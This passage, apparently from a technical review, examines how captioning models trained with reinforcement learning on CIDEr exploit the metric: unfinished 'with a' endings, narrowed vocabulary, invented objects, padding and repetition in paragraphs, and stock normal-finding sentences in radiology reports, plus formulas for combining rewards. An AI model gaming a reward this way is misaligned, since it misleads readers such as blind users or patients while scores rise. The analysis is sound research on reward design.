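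Such a fragment can raise a caption's CIDEr score. Suppose the references for a picture describe someone holding a phone "in a kitchen", "in a room" and "in a café". A model that can't predict the right noun can still write "in a". The added words match 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams in all three references and bring the caption closer to their length. Naming the place would risk adding a rare word that doesn't match, so the caption scores best if it stops just before the noun.

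Rennie and colleagues responded by counting the end marker as a word. A finished caption can then match n-grams such as "kitchen" plus the end marker, while a caption that stops at "in a" ends with an n-gram that matches nothing, which lowers its score. They report that this solved the problem completely. They also had to give the model credit for the first end marker it produced, because otherwise it wrote run-on sentences.

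In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained their own SCST models on CIDEr and found that 46.4% of the captions ended in phrases such as "with a", "on a" or "of a". One such caption, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", scored 160.1. Guo and colleagues blame the reward but don't say whether their scoring counted the end marker, so their models may have had the fault that Rennie and colleagues had already fixed.

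They also measured how much of the CIDEr gain came from these endings, by deleting them and scoring the captions again.

| Model | Cross-entropy | SCST | SCST, bad endings deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 89.8 | 101.8 | 96.1 |
| With attention | 95.1 | 105.7 | 100.8 |

In both models, nearly half of the improvement disappeared once the unfinished phrases were gone. The cross-entropy models had no such endings. The remaining improvement, about six points, could reflect better captions.

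Guo and colleagues' remedy keeps the reward unchanged but restricts which words the model can choose. They collected all the 3-grams or 4-grams that occur at least five times in the human training captions, and during sampling the model may choose only words that complete one of these. This cut the possible next words from more than 9,000 to 56 on average and removed the bad endings. In a later version, they used a small neural language model trained on the same captions to determine which words were plausible. The attention model then produced no bad endings and reached a CIDEr score of 105.9, about the same as the faulty model's 105.7, so at least in this setting a high score didn't require broken sentences.

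Ten volunteers compared captions from the 4-gram version with captions from ordinary SCST, for 200 pictures. They preferred the 4-gram version 400 times and ordinary SCST 251 times, and saw no clear difference 349 times. Yet ordinary SCST scored higher on the COCO server, 109.3 against 104.7, even though 72.7% of its captions there had bad endings.

### A smaller vocabulary

A narrowing vocabulary is harder to spot in a handful of captions than broken endings are, because each caption can look fine on its own. *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto, 2023) gives an example in which a model trained on CIDEr described four different photographs as "a group of boats sitting in the water". One was a black-and-white picture of boats at a pier, and another showed small boats tied together at night.

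They trace this to sampling. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only words that the model samples. After cross-entropy training, a model favours words that are frequent in the training captions, so it samples those most often and they get most of the reinforcement. This makes frequent words even more probable, and the model samples rare words even less. The same would happen with other rewards.

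CIDEr gives rare words more weight than common ones, so a rare word raises the score more if it matches the references and lowers it more if it doesn't. Choosing a specific word therefore often lowers the expected reward, even when the word is correct.

Honda and colleagues counted how many different words, from a vocabulary of 9,487, three kinds of model used in captions for the COCO test pictures. To measure how specific each caption was, they also gave it to an image search model and checked whether the right picture came first among all the test pictures.

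| Model | Training | CIDEr | Different words | Right picture found first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2in | Cross-entropy | 110.7 | 689 | 19.0% |
| Att2in | CIDEr | 117.4 | 445 | 16.3% |
| UpDown | Cross-entropy | 109.2 | 878 | 21.8% |
| UpDown | CIDEr | 122.7 | 577 | 21.1% |
| Transformer | Cross-entropy | 112.2 | 935 | 26.5% |
| Transformer | CIDEr | 127.7 | 753 | 26.6% |

Training on CIDEr shrank the working vocabulary by a fifth to a third. The search results were more mixed. Att2in's captions became less specific, but the result for the Transformer, the strongest of the three models, hardly changed. The Transformer's captions may have become more accurate in other ways that made up for the lost words, but they did not become more specific, even though its CIDEr score rose by more than 15 points.

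The missing words could be recovered. Honda and colleagues retrained only the CIDEr-trained Transformer's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities. They made a single pass over the human captions and weighted the loss towards words the model had underused. The vocabulary grew from 753 to 1,776 words, and the search model found the right picture 32.5% of the time, but CIDEr fell from 127.7 to 103.1.

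This retraining lowered CIDEr by nearly 25 points, but crowdworkers who rated captions for 50 of the pictures did not score the retrained model lower. On a scale of 1 to 5, it got 4.45 for correctness and 4.84 for fluency, against 4.42 and 4.83 before. They also found its captions more specific. Fifty pictures are too few to detect a slight loss of quality, but if CIDEr measured what readers care about, the effect of such a large drop should have been visible in the ratings.

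Examples from Rennie and colleagues show the same concentration of probability within a single caption. For a test picture of a bird, their attention models gave "a white bird flying over a body of water" as the top caption both before and after SCST, but its average probability per word (a geometric mean) rose from 63% to 98%. This leaves little probability for other wordings, and the loss of diversity is one reason later work mixed CIDEr with other training signals.

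### Objects that are not in the picture

Even a fluent, complete caption can mention objects that aren't in the picture. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) measures this error with a metric called CHAIR. CHAIR searches a caption for the 80 kinds of object that COCO's annotators marked in the pictures, or their synonyms, and counts an object as invented if neither the annotations nor the human captions for that picture contain it.

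The table compares five models before and after SCST on CIDEr. Its last two columns give the share of captions with at least one invented object.

| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | Invented objects before | Invented objects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
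| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

Self-critical training raised CIDEr in all five models. Invented objects became more common in the three models with attention, which were also the best, with the largest increase in TopDown. The two models without attention had invented the most objects before this training and got no worse. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) later reported the same general pattern of higher scores on caption metrics and more hallucination.

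Part of the increase depends on how the model generates captions after training. The figures in the table come from beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step and picks the best at the end. When Att2In generated captions greedily after SCST, 10.8% of them contained invented objects, compared with 12.2% under beam search. The greedy rate equals the model's beam search rate before SCST. SCST compares samples with the greedy caption, so it directly improves greedy generation.

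Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalize invented objects enough. In one of their examples, a picture shows a woman talking on a phone. The caption "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 0.54, while another model's caption scored 0.87 even though it added that she was sitting on a bench, which wasn't in the picture. For captions from the TopDown model trained with cross-entropy, the correlation between CIDEr score and the absence of invented objects was only 0.19.

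The invented collection from the previous section shows why guessing raises the average score. The reference is again "a dog lies on a red couch", and the score uses single words and the length penalty. Suppose the model assigns a high probability to "dog" but not to any one word for what the dog is lying on.

- If it stops at "a dog lies", it scores 0.58.
- If it adds "on a couch", it scores 0.92.
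- If it adds a wrong object that is as rare as "couch", it scores 0.56.

A wrong guess lowers the score by 0.02 and a right one raises it by 0.34, so naming an object raises the expected score once the model is about 6% sure of it. Without the length penalty, the threshold would be 42%. A real model has other options, such as filling the space with something it is sure of. But a reader who depends on the caption, such as a blind person, would hardly want it to name a couch at 6% or even 42% confidence.

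The objects that models invent look like guesses of this kind. They tend to come late in the sentence, on average as the sixth of nine words, and they fit the words before them. The most common is a dining table, which often follows "sitting" or "on top of". Models that invented more objects also made errors closer to the predictions of a language model that had no access to the picture.

A lower CIDEr score can go with fewer invented objects. Rohrbach and colleagues also evaluated a model that another group had trained to write captions a second network could not tell from human ones. This model scored 79.3 on CIDEr, compared with 100.4 for its cross-entropy version, but 8.2% of its captions contained invented objects, compared with 10.7%.

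### When machine captions outscore human ones

Captioning systems outscored people on CIDEr before SCST was published. In the 2015 COCO challenge, the best system scored 0.943 with five references per picture, according to *Show and Tell* (2016), by the Google team that tied for first place. The extra human captions that Chen and colleagues had collected scored 0.854, which put them eighth. Judges still rated the human captions higher, finding 63.8% of them equal to or better than another person's caption, against 27.3% for Google's system.

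The Google team had used CIDEr to choose settings, though not for training. The change that helped most was keeping only three partial captions in beam search. The team was therefore already selecting for the metric to some extent, and reinforcement learning made that selection far more thorough. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) reported that by 2021 the human captions had dropped to 250th place on the COCO leaderboard.

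Kasai and colleagues checked these rankings against human ratings. For each of 500 test pictures, they rated one human caption and captions from four models, without knowing where each caption came from. They scored accuracy and coverage from 1 to 5, averaged the two, and subtracted small amounts for problems such as bad grammar. One rater scored each caption and a second checked the scores. The table leaves out VinVL-base, a smaller version of VinVL-large with slightly lower scores.

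| Captions by | CIDEr | Accuracy | Coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 111.5 | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 |
| VinVL-large (trained on CIDEr) | 141.8 | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 |
| Unified-VLP (trained on CIDEr) | 128.5 | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Up-Down (cross-entropy only) | 110.7 | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 |

The human captions scored level with Up-Down, the model that the raters liked least, on CIDEr, and 30 points below VinVL-large. Yet the raters clearly ranked the human captions first, especially for coverage. The comparison favours people somewhat, because Kasai and colleagues replaced the 13% of human captions that were careless enough to score below 4, so that the models would be compared with people who make a reasonable effort.

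One picture shows how the gap arises. A broken fire hydrant sprays water over a street, and the spray makes a rainbow. The human caption mentioned the rainbow and scored 120.5. One model's caption, "A red fire hydrant spraying water on a street", left it out and scored 205.2. Another model wrote the same sentence with "spewing" instead of "spraying", which lowered the score by 66 points to 139.2. Models often missed what was unusual about a picture, which is often the reason for describing it.

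The table doesn't show that training on CIDEr caused the missing coverage. Up-Down had no such training and covered even less, and the models also differ in size and training data. CIDEr ranked the four models in the same order as the raters did. It failed when the comparison included captions written by people who were not trying to match a consensus.

The ratings also favour CIDEr training on fluency, which was no longer a problem. The average deduction for bad English was about 0.01 points, and the three CIDEr-trained models lost less than the human captions did. These models no longer had the problem with "with a" endings seen in 2018.

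## Why do the failures grow with length?

By 2021, captioning models trained on CIDEr wrote fluent single sentences. On longer texts, models trained the same way still repeated words and phrases, and CIDEr scores were only weakly related to which text people preferred. Several properties of CIDEr do limited harm in a text of ten words but much more in one of forty or a hundred.

### How well do overlap metrics match people on detailed captions?

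In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 6,522 human choices between two detailed captions of the same photograph. The captions came from people and from 14 vision-language models (language models that also take images as input). Annotators picked the caption that was more accurate and covered more of the important content, or declared a tie. In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate 500 detailed captions one at a time, and proposed DCScore, which splits a caption into single claims to score its correctness and completeness.

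| Score | Cheng and colleagues: human choices matched | Cheng and colleagues: correlation with human ranking of models | Ye, Zeng and colleagues: correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.28 | 0.05 |
| SPICE | 41.7% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| BLEU (up to 4-grams) | 47.4% | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Caption length alone | 58.5% | 0.71 | |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 0.93 | |
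| DCScore | | | 0.66 |
| Another annotator | 68.3% | | |

CIDEr came last in every column. It matched 38.4% of the annotators' choices, which may be no better than guessing, since random verdicts with the same share of ties as the annotators' would match between a third and a half. CIDEr also did no better on the easiest pairs, such as GPT-4o against the much weaker LLaVA-1.5 (37.8%), than on the closest ones (38.7%).

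Always choosing the longer caption matched human choices slightly more often than METEOR did. Much of METEOR's agreement with those choices may therefore come from giving longer captions higher scores, which would make it a risky reward.

In *VELA*, Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025) collected separate ratings for descriptiveness (roughly coverage), relevance (roughly accuracy) and fluency. Their captions average more than 100 words. CIDEr's rank correlation with the ratings was between −0.07 and 0.07 for all three qualities on both test sets. Human performance on the same test was between 0.47 and 0.56 for descriptiveness and relevance, so disagreement among raters doesn't explain CIDEr's low correlations. BLEU reached about 0.3 for descriptiveness but only 0.02 and −0.10 for relevance, so it carried almost no information about whether a caption was accurate.

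For short captions, *Rigel* reports correlations between CIDEr and human judgments of 0.38 to 0.49 on three standard collections. On a fourth, the correlation is 0.13, but no metric exceeded 0.21 there. Long video captions show the same weakness as long image captions. In *TimeChat-Captioner* (2026), CIDEr agreed with the human preference in 47.5% of 122 pairs and METEOR in 55.7%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

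The old and new tests differ in more than length. Part of CIDEr's good record on short captions came from pairs in which one caption belonged to a different picture, and detailed captions from current models are rarely that wrong. But this difference can't fully explain the failures, since CIDEr also failed on the easy pairs in CapArena.

### A length penalty that counts words

CIDEr-D's length penalty depends only on how many words too long or too short a text is. A text that is 20 words off keeps 0.4% of its score. This is reasonable for a 10-word reference, because 20 extra words make the caption three times as long as the reference. But with a 40-word reference, a text 20 words short is still half the expected length, yet it gets the same penalty. With a reference of 171 words, the average for the thorough human descriptions mentioned earlier, a text only 10% too short keeps less than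 2% of its score.

Paragraphs written about images vary in length far more than COCO captions do. *A Hierarchical Approach for Generating Descriptive Image Paragraphs* (Krause, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) presents a dataset of 19,551 pictures with one paragraph each. The paragraphs average 67.5 words, with a standard deviation of about 26. If two people described the same picture, and their lengths varied independently along a bell curve with that spread, the length penalty would reduce the score of one description against the other to 0.16 of its value, on average. With COCO's standard deviation of 2.2 words, the figure would be 0.89. These estimates are rough. Two descriptions of the same picture probably differ less in length than this assumes, because some of the spread comes from pictures that call for more words than others.

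In training, the penalty lets a model raise its reward by padding. In the example below, the reference has 40 different words of equal weight, and the model can get 20 of them right. The table shows scores for three texts the model could write, using single words only and leaving out the factor of 10. The last column uses CIDEr-R, a variant described below.

| Generated text | CIDEr-D | CIDEr-R |
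|---|---|---|
| The 20 correct words | 0.003 | 0.67 |
| The 20 correct words, each written twice | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| The 20 correct words and 20 wrong ones | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under CIDEr-D, if a text has 20 words and its reference has 40, writing every word twice raises the score more than a hundredfold. Clipping gives the repeated words no credit, but the gain from matching the reference length far outweighs that. Adding twenty wrong words instead would raise the score even more, so the length penalty can encourage false statements as well as repetition.

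### CIDEr-R

Dos Santos and colleagues designed CIDEr-R to remove this incentive. It keeps CIDEr-D's clipped cosine and replaces the length penalty with two new terms. The first measures the difference in length relative to the length of the reference:

$$\text{Pen}_L(c, s) = e^{-\frac{(l(c) - l(s))^2}{l(s)^2}}$$

Here $c$ is the generated text, $s$ is the reference and $l$ is length in words. If a text is 20 words longer or shorter than a 40-word reference, its length penalty factor is 0.78 in CIDEr-R and 0.004 in CIDEr-D. The two metrics penalize length differences equally when the reference has about 8.5 words, and CIDEr-R penalizes them less when the reference is longer.

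The second term lowers the score when a word occurs too often or too rarely:

$$\text{Pen}_R(c, s) = \prod_{w \in c} f(w)^{1/l(c)}$$

The product has one factor, $f(w)$, for each distinct word $w$ in the generated text. If the reference also contains the word, $f(w)$ is 1 divided by one plus the difference between the word's counts in the two texts. If it doesn't, $f(w)$ is 1 divided by the word's count in the generated text. For example, a word that appears twice in the generated text and once in the reference gets 1/2, and a word that appears three times in the generated text but not in the reference gets 1/3.

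The score multiplies the cosine by a weighted combination of the two terms:

$$\text{CIDEr-R}_n(c, S) = \frac{10}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{sim}_n(c, s_j) \; \text{Pen}_R(c, s_j)^{0.8} \; \text{Pen}_L(c, s_j)^{0.2}$$

Dos Santos and colleagues found the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 by random search. With an exponent of only 0.2, the length term has little effect on the score. The 0.78 in the example becomes 0.95, and the term would still be 0.82 for a text of almost no words. In the table of three texts, the short correct text now scores highest. However, the new metric also removes most of the pressure to write a full-length description, and only the cosine still lowers the score for omissions.

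### What training on CIDEr-R changed

To compare the two rewards, dos Santos and colleagues trained AoANet, an attention-based captioning model, on seven datasets. They trained each model for two passes with cross-entropy and fifteen with SCST, and repeated every run three times. Two of the datasets contain the same 77,719 COCO pictures, one with five references per picture and the other with only the longest. Two others are subsets of #PraCegoVer, the Portuguese Instagram collection, one limited to descriptions of at most 10 words and the other to at most 20.

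In each pair of scores below, the first is for training on CIDEr-D and the second for training on CIDEr-R.

| Dataset | References per picture | Mean length (standard deviation) | CIDEr-D | METEOR | BLEU (up to 4-grams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 5 | 10.5 (2.2) | 120.5 / 116.2 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 36.5 / 35.9 |
| COCO subset | 5 | 10.6 (2.8) | 115.3 / 108.5 | 27.0 / 25.6 | 34.9 / 33.3 |
| COCO subset, longest reference | 1 | 13.7 (3.9) | 97.9 / 93.5 | 16.7 / 15.6 | 11.0 / 9.5 |
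| Flickr30k | several | 12.3 (5.2) | 45.3 / 44.2 | 18.3 / 17.8 | 21.7 / 21.1 |
| #PraCegoVer, up to 10 words | 1 | 7.9 (1.7) | 8.8 / 9.3 | 6.4 / 6.2 | 1.0 / 1.1 |
| #PraCegoVer, up to 20 words | 1 | 13.8 (4.3) | 9.5 / 10.9 | 7.9 / 6.7 | 1.8 / 1.7 |
| #PraCegoVer, 63,000 posts | 1 | 37.8 (26.8) | 4.7 / 3.3 | 7.1 / 5.0 | 1.6 / 0.7 |

On the long descriptions in the last row, which CIDEr-R was meant for, training on CIDEr-R raised its own score from 10.8 to 12.6 but lowered every other metric, including ROUGE-L, which fell from 14.5 to 12.6. Dos Santos and colleagues set ROUGE-L, METEOR and BLEU aside because they agree poorly with human judgment. That objection is fair, but no independent metric shows that training on CIDEr-R helped on the long dataset.

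Other results give slightly better support. On #PraCegoVer descriptions of up to 20 words, models trained on CIDEr-R scored higher even on CIDEr-D. On the COCO subset with one reference, SPICE rose from 22.7 to 23.5, although it fell on the three datasets with several references. As a measure, CIDEr-R also did a little better than CIDEr-D. It gave the correct caption the higher score in 4 of the 15 triplets described earlier, while CIDEr-D did so in 1. With a single reference, CIDEr-R was 1.2 percentage points more accurate on pairs of machine captions.

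The main argument for CIDEr-R comes from examples. Models trained on CIDEr-D repeated words even on the COCO subset, where the references average under 14 words. For a picture of a cat, one of them produced "a black and white cat sitting in a mirror looking in a mirror", while the model trained on CIDEr-R produced "a cat sitting in front of a mirror". The reference has only 8 words, so the CIDEr-D model appears to have padded its caption towards the typical length of its training data.

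One picture in the long dataset shows three women, all named in the reference, hugging in a bookshop. The model trained on CIDEr-D described a woman holding "a book with books" (in translation) and added a garbled line of text about a party. The model trained on CIDEr-R wrote five short, clean sentences, but it placed the scene in a library and called one of the women Bárbara, which is not one of the three names. Dos Santos and colleagues conclude that CIDEr-R leads to more descriptive captions. Without reader ratings, the examples support only the narrower claim that it reduces repetition.

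The table also shows that length can't explain all of the poor results. The shortest #PraCegoVer descriptions are shorter than COCO captions, yet models trained on them reached a CIDEr-D score of about 9, compared with 120 on COCO. These models had 8,531 training examples, compared with 113,287 for COCO, and only one reference per picture. People writing on Instagram also mention names and places that nobody could identify from the picture.

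### One reference and many valid wordings

With only one reference, CIDEr has no consensus to measure, so the score depends on what one writer mentioned and how they worded it. The two versions of the COCO subset illustrate the effect because they contain the same pictures. With one reference instead of five, BLEU for the models trained on CIDEr-D fell from 34.9 to 11.0, and METEOR fell from 27.0 to 16.7. Most of that drop probably reflects fewer wordings to match rather than worse captions, since SPICE rose from 20.3 to 22.7.

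*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026), a paper on video captions, points out that the overlap metrics were designed for short outputs with few correct answers. A long description leaves the writer much more choice. If a picture has ten facts worth stating and each has three natural phrasings, the same content can be worded in 3^10, or 59,049, ways, even if the order of the facts is fixed.

The choice of content matters at least as much. Short captions of one picture mostly name the same main object and action. In longer descriptions, writers add details, and they pick different ones. Suppose a picture has 30 facts worth mentioning and two careful people each mention 12 of them at random. They will share 4.8 facts on average, or 40% of the facts in each description. If they use the same phrase for half of the shared facts, only 20% of their phrases match, although both descriptions are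 accurate and equally complete. *CapProbe* (2026) also notes that several valid detailed descriptions may have few n-grams in common.

Krause and colleagues collected a second human paragraph for each of 500 pictures and scored it against the first. These paragraphs had a CIDEr score of 28.6, whereas extra human captions on COCO had scored 85.4 against five references. They also tried SPICE, which doesn't depend on exact phrasing, but human paragraphs scored considerably lower on it than machine-written ones did. They attribute this to SPICE being unable to track references such as "the girl" or "she" across sentences, or to distinguish two objects of the same kind.

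### Repetition in paragraphs

When good text can earn only a low matching score, odd text can compete with it for reward, and in paragraphs the repetition was severe. In *Training for Diversity in Image Paragraph Captioning*, Melas-Kyriazi, Han and Rush (2018) trained a single-sentence captioning model on paragraphs collected by Krause and colleagues. For a picture of a skateboarder, the model wrote "The man is wearing a black shirt and black pants" seven times. Its paragraphs contained an average of 25.9 repeated 3-grams, compared with 0.62 in human paragraphs.

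The repetition appeared after cross-entropy training alone, so CIDEr can't have caused it. But SCST didn't fix it. CIDEr rose only from 12.9 to 13.8, and the other metrics fell slightly. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues attribute this to the greedy paragraph that SCST uses for comparison. When that paragraph just repeats one sentence, the model learns little from beating it.

They added a penalty on repeated 3-grams, usually known as a trigram penalty. Before the model chooses its next word, the penalty changes each candidate's raw score:

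$$o_w \rightarrow o_w - \alpha k_w$$

Here $o_w$ is the raw score of word $w$, and $k_w$ is how many times the paragraph already contains the 3-gram that $w$ would complete. The best setting was $\alpha = 2$, with which one earlier occurrence cuts the word's odds to about 14% of their original value and two cut them to about 2%. The model can therefore still repeat a phrase when it has no good alternative. The penalty applies to the greedy paragraph used for comparison in training and to the model's final output, but it doesn't change the reward.

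| Training | Trigram penalty | CIDEr | METEOR | Repeated 3-grams | Different 3-grams shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | no | 12.9 | 13.7 | 25.9 | 2.23 |
| Cross-entropy | yes | 22.7 | 15.2 | 0.67 | 2.97 |
| SCST | no | 13.8 | 13.6 | | |
| SCST | yes | 30.6 | 17.9 | 3.70 | 3.49 |

The penalty alone, without reinforcement learning, produced more than half of the total gain in CIDEr. SCST then added almost 8 points, but even with the penalty, it raised the number of repeated 3-grams from 0.67 to 3.70. Training on CIDEr thus brought back some of the repetition that the penalty had removed.

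The best model from Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues scored 30.6 on CIDEr, higher than the 28.6 that Krause and colleagues measured for a second human paragraph. But the model's paragraphs shared only about 3.5 different 3-grams with references that contain roughly 65. With so little shared text, the higher score is almost no evidence of better quality, and Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues collected no human ratings that could show whether the model's paragraphs were better.

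Xu, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Medical Report Generation with X-Linear Attention and Repetition Penalty*, trained a medical report generator on CIDEr with SCST and attributed the generator's repeated terms to the reward. When they added the same trigram penalty, CIDEr on IU X-Ray, a public collection of chest X-rays, fell from 0.451 to 0.433 (on the scale that runs to 10), while METEOR rose from 0.180 to 0.184 and BLEU from 0.131 to 0.140. The changes are small, but they suggest that some of the repeated phrases had been raising the CIDEr score.

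*Towards Diverse Paragraph Captioning for Untrimmed Videos* (2021) combined CIDEr with a second reward for phrases that are rare in the training texts. CIDEr was still needed to keep the text relevant, because a reward for rarity alone would also favor meaningless phrases.

### One number for a whole report

The penalty for a single error shrinks as the text grows. If all words carry equal weight, one wrong word lowers the single-word cosine from 1 to 0.90 in a ten-word caption, but only to 0.993 in a 150-word description. The error also becomes harder to detect. If a report has ten sentences that vary equally and independently in quality, nine tenths of the variation in the reward that applies to any one sentence comes from the other nine. Because SCST gives every word in a text the same advantage, it makes a good sentence in a poor report less likely and a false sentence in a good report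 more likely. This averages out over enough samples, but longer texts need more samples.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid Retrieval-Generation Reinforced Agent for Medical Image Report Generation*, tried to give each sentence its own credit. Their reward, sometimes called delta CIDEr, is the change in score when the sentence joins the report:

$$R_{\text{sent}}(y_i) = f(y_1, \dots, y_i) - f(y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

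Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th sentence and $f$ is the CIDEr score of the report so far against the radiologist's full report. Each sentence's reward also includes the gains of later sentences, with less weight the further away they are, because an early sentence affects what follows. Single words get a similar reward, computed against the matching sentence of the reference.

Delta CIDEr can tell a useful sentence from a useless one, but it also depends on where the sentence stands. Take a 40-word report made of four sentences of 10 words each, and suppose that all four match the reference perfectly. With single words of equal weight, and before adding any later gains, they earn:

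| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| With CIDEr-D's length penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

The cosine alone gives the first sentence half of the credit. With the length penalty, the first two sentences get almost nothing because the report is still far too short, and the last sentence gets most of the total. Adding later gains to each sentence's reward evens this out somewhat, but the more weight those gains get, the closer the reward comes to a single number for everything that follows.

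In Li and colleagues' experiments on CX-CHR, a private collection of Chinese chest X-ray reports, reinforcement learning raised CIDEr from 2.800 to 2.895. They didn't compare their system with one trained on a whole-report reward, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the sentence-level credit.

### Stock sentences in medical reports

Radiology reports contain many sentences about normal findings, and radiologists reuse them. Some version of "the lungs are clear" appears in 23.6% of the IU X-Ray training reports, and a sentence ruling out both pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) appears in 18.4%. Such sentences are easy to reproduce word for word. Abnormal findings matter more to the patient, but they are rarer and vary more in wording.

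Li and colleagues built their system around this pattern. For each sentence, it either retrieves a template from a list of common sentences or writes the sentence from scratch. On CX-CHR, they also tested the retrieval part of the trained system alone and a separate model that wrote every sentence from scratch. The table compares overlap scores with precision on the ten most frequent abnormality terms.

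| System | CIDEr | BLEU (up to 4-grams) | Precision on abnormality terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates only | 2.565 | 0.409 | 14.1% |
| New sentences only | 0.361 | 0.121 | 27.5% |
| Both, with reinforcement learning | 2.895 | 0.486 | 29.2% |

The templates alone scored seven times as high on CIDEr as the newly written sentences, but had about half the precision on abnormalities. The full system did best on both measures, and 83.5% of its sentences were templates. In a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, participants preferred its reports to those with only new sentences, by 52% to 23%. They compared the reports with the radiologist's text and were not asked to read the X-ray.

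CIDEr's rarity weights should partly counteract this. A phrase found in 23.6% of reports has a weight of 1.4, and one found in 1% has a weight of 4.6. But as with rare words in short captions, the larger weight penalizes a model whose wording differs from the reference, so a stock sentence is the safer choice even when the abnormality is visible.

Li and colleagues used the same effect in a final processing step. If a finished report didn't mention one of four common topics, such as heart size, they added a stock sentence saying it was normal. This raised the overlap scores, especially BLEU, but didn't change how well the system detected abnormality terms. On IU X-Ray, an ordinary captioning model had zero precision on abnormality terms but still scored 0.294 on CIDEr, compared with 0.343 for their full system.

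## How are several rewards combined into one?

An X-ray report can get a high CIDEr score and still leave out the abnormality. Developers usually address this by adding other scores, such as a check on the findings or a grade for fluency. But SCST and GRPO require a single number per text, so the developer must combine the scores with a formula, and a poor one can cancel out the effect of a good score.

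### Sums of scores and sums of losses

The simplest hybrid reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\, r_k(w)$$

The combined reward is the weighted sum $\sum_k \lambda_k r_k(w)$, where $r_k(w)$ is the score of text $w$ on the $k$-th measure and $\lambda_k$ is that measure's weight. Suppose accuracy (the share of claims that are true) has weight 0.5, coverage 0.3 and fluency 0.2. A text that scores 0.9 on accuracy, 0.4 on coverage and 0.8 on fluency gets a reward of 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.73. A text that scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 also gets 0.73. Training treats the two as equally good, although one claim in ten is false in the first text and four in ten are false in the second.

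It is also possible to add losses instead of scores. Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, trained video captioning models on a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning:

$$L = (1-\gamma)\, L_{\text{XE}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{RL}}$$

$L_{\text{XE}}$, the imitation term, is the cross-entropy loss on the human reference, $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the negative of the expected reward, and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. They kept the imitation term because a model can raise an overlap score with text that reads badly, while learning to predict the words of human sentences teaches it fluent wording. However, the imitation term isn't computed on the model's own texts, so it can't penalize a particular bad sample.

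The reward's share of the update depends on the size of the advantage as well as on $\gamma$. For a reference word with probability $p$, the cross-entropy gradient is $p - 1$, the same as SCST gives a sampled word of that probability with an advantage of 1. With an advantage of 0.20, as in the earlier example, and $\gamma = 0.5$, the cross-entropy term's gradient is therefore five times as large as the reward term's. The two would be equal at a $\gamma$ of about 0.83, but if the advantages shrank later in training, the cross-entropy term would again be larger.

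### Penalties and gates

A conditional penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\delta$ from a score, but only when the text fails a check:

$$r(w) = \begin{cases} r_1(w) - \delta & \text{if } c(w) < \beta \\ r_1(w) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $c(w)$ is the result of the check and $\beta$ is the pass mark. Pasunuru and Bansal used this form to lower the CIDEr score of captions that didn't follow logically from a reference.

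The penalty fails if it is too small. With $\delta = 0.45$, a false caption that scores 1.40 drops to 0.95, which is still higher than a true caption's 0.80. The penalty also has no effect when every sample in a group fails the check, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and so cancels the equal deductions. A text just above the pass mark earns no more reward by improving further on that check.

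A gate switches one term off when some quantity $x$ leaves an allowed range:

$$\tilde{r}_k(w) = \begin{cases} r_k(w) & \text{if } a \le x(w) \le b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ye, Saveris and colleagues, in their captioning work at Apple, used the caption's length relative to the reference as $x$ and switched off the language score. The quantity $x$ can also be another reward. For example, a gate can give credit for a short answer only if it is correct.

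A length gate can lower a text's reward by no more than the term it switches off. If fluency has a weight of 0.2, an overlong text loses at most 0.2, and it may make up for that by covering more of the picture. The gate also doesn't reward texts for getting closer to the allowed range, because a text that is ten words too long loses as much as one that is two hundred words too long. The model can therefore learn from the gate only if some of its samples fall within the range.

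### Equal weights, unequal influence

It would be natural to read the weights as shares of influence, but they aren't. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how strongly each term in a plain sum correlates with the advantage $A$ that GRPO computes from it:

$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma_i\, \sigma}$$

In this formula, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of term $i$ among texts sampled for the same input, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and the covariances measure how much the terms vary together. If the terms are uncorrelated, the right-hand side reduces to $\sigma_i / \sigma$, so a term that varies five times as much as another has five times the influence. A weight changes a term's influence only by scaling its spread.

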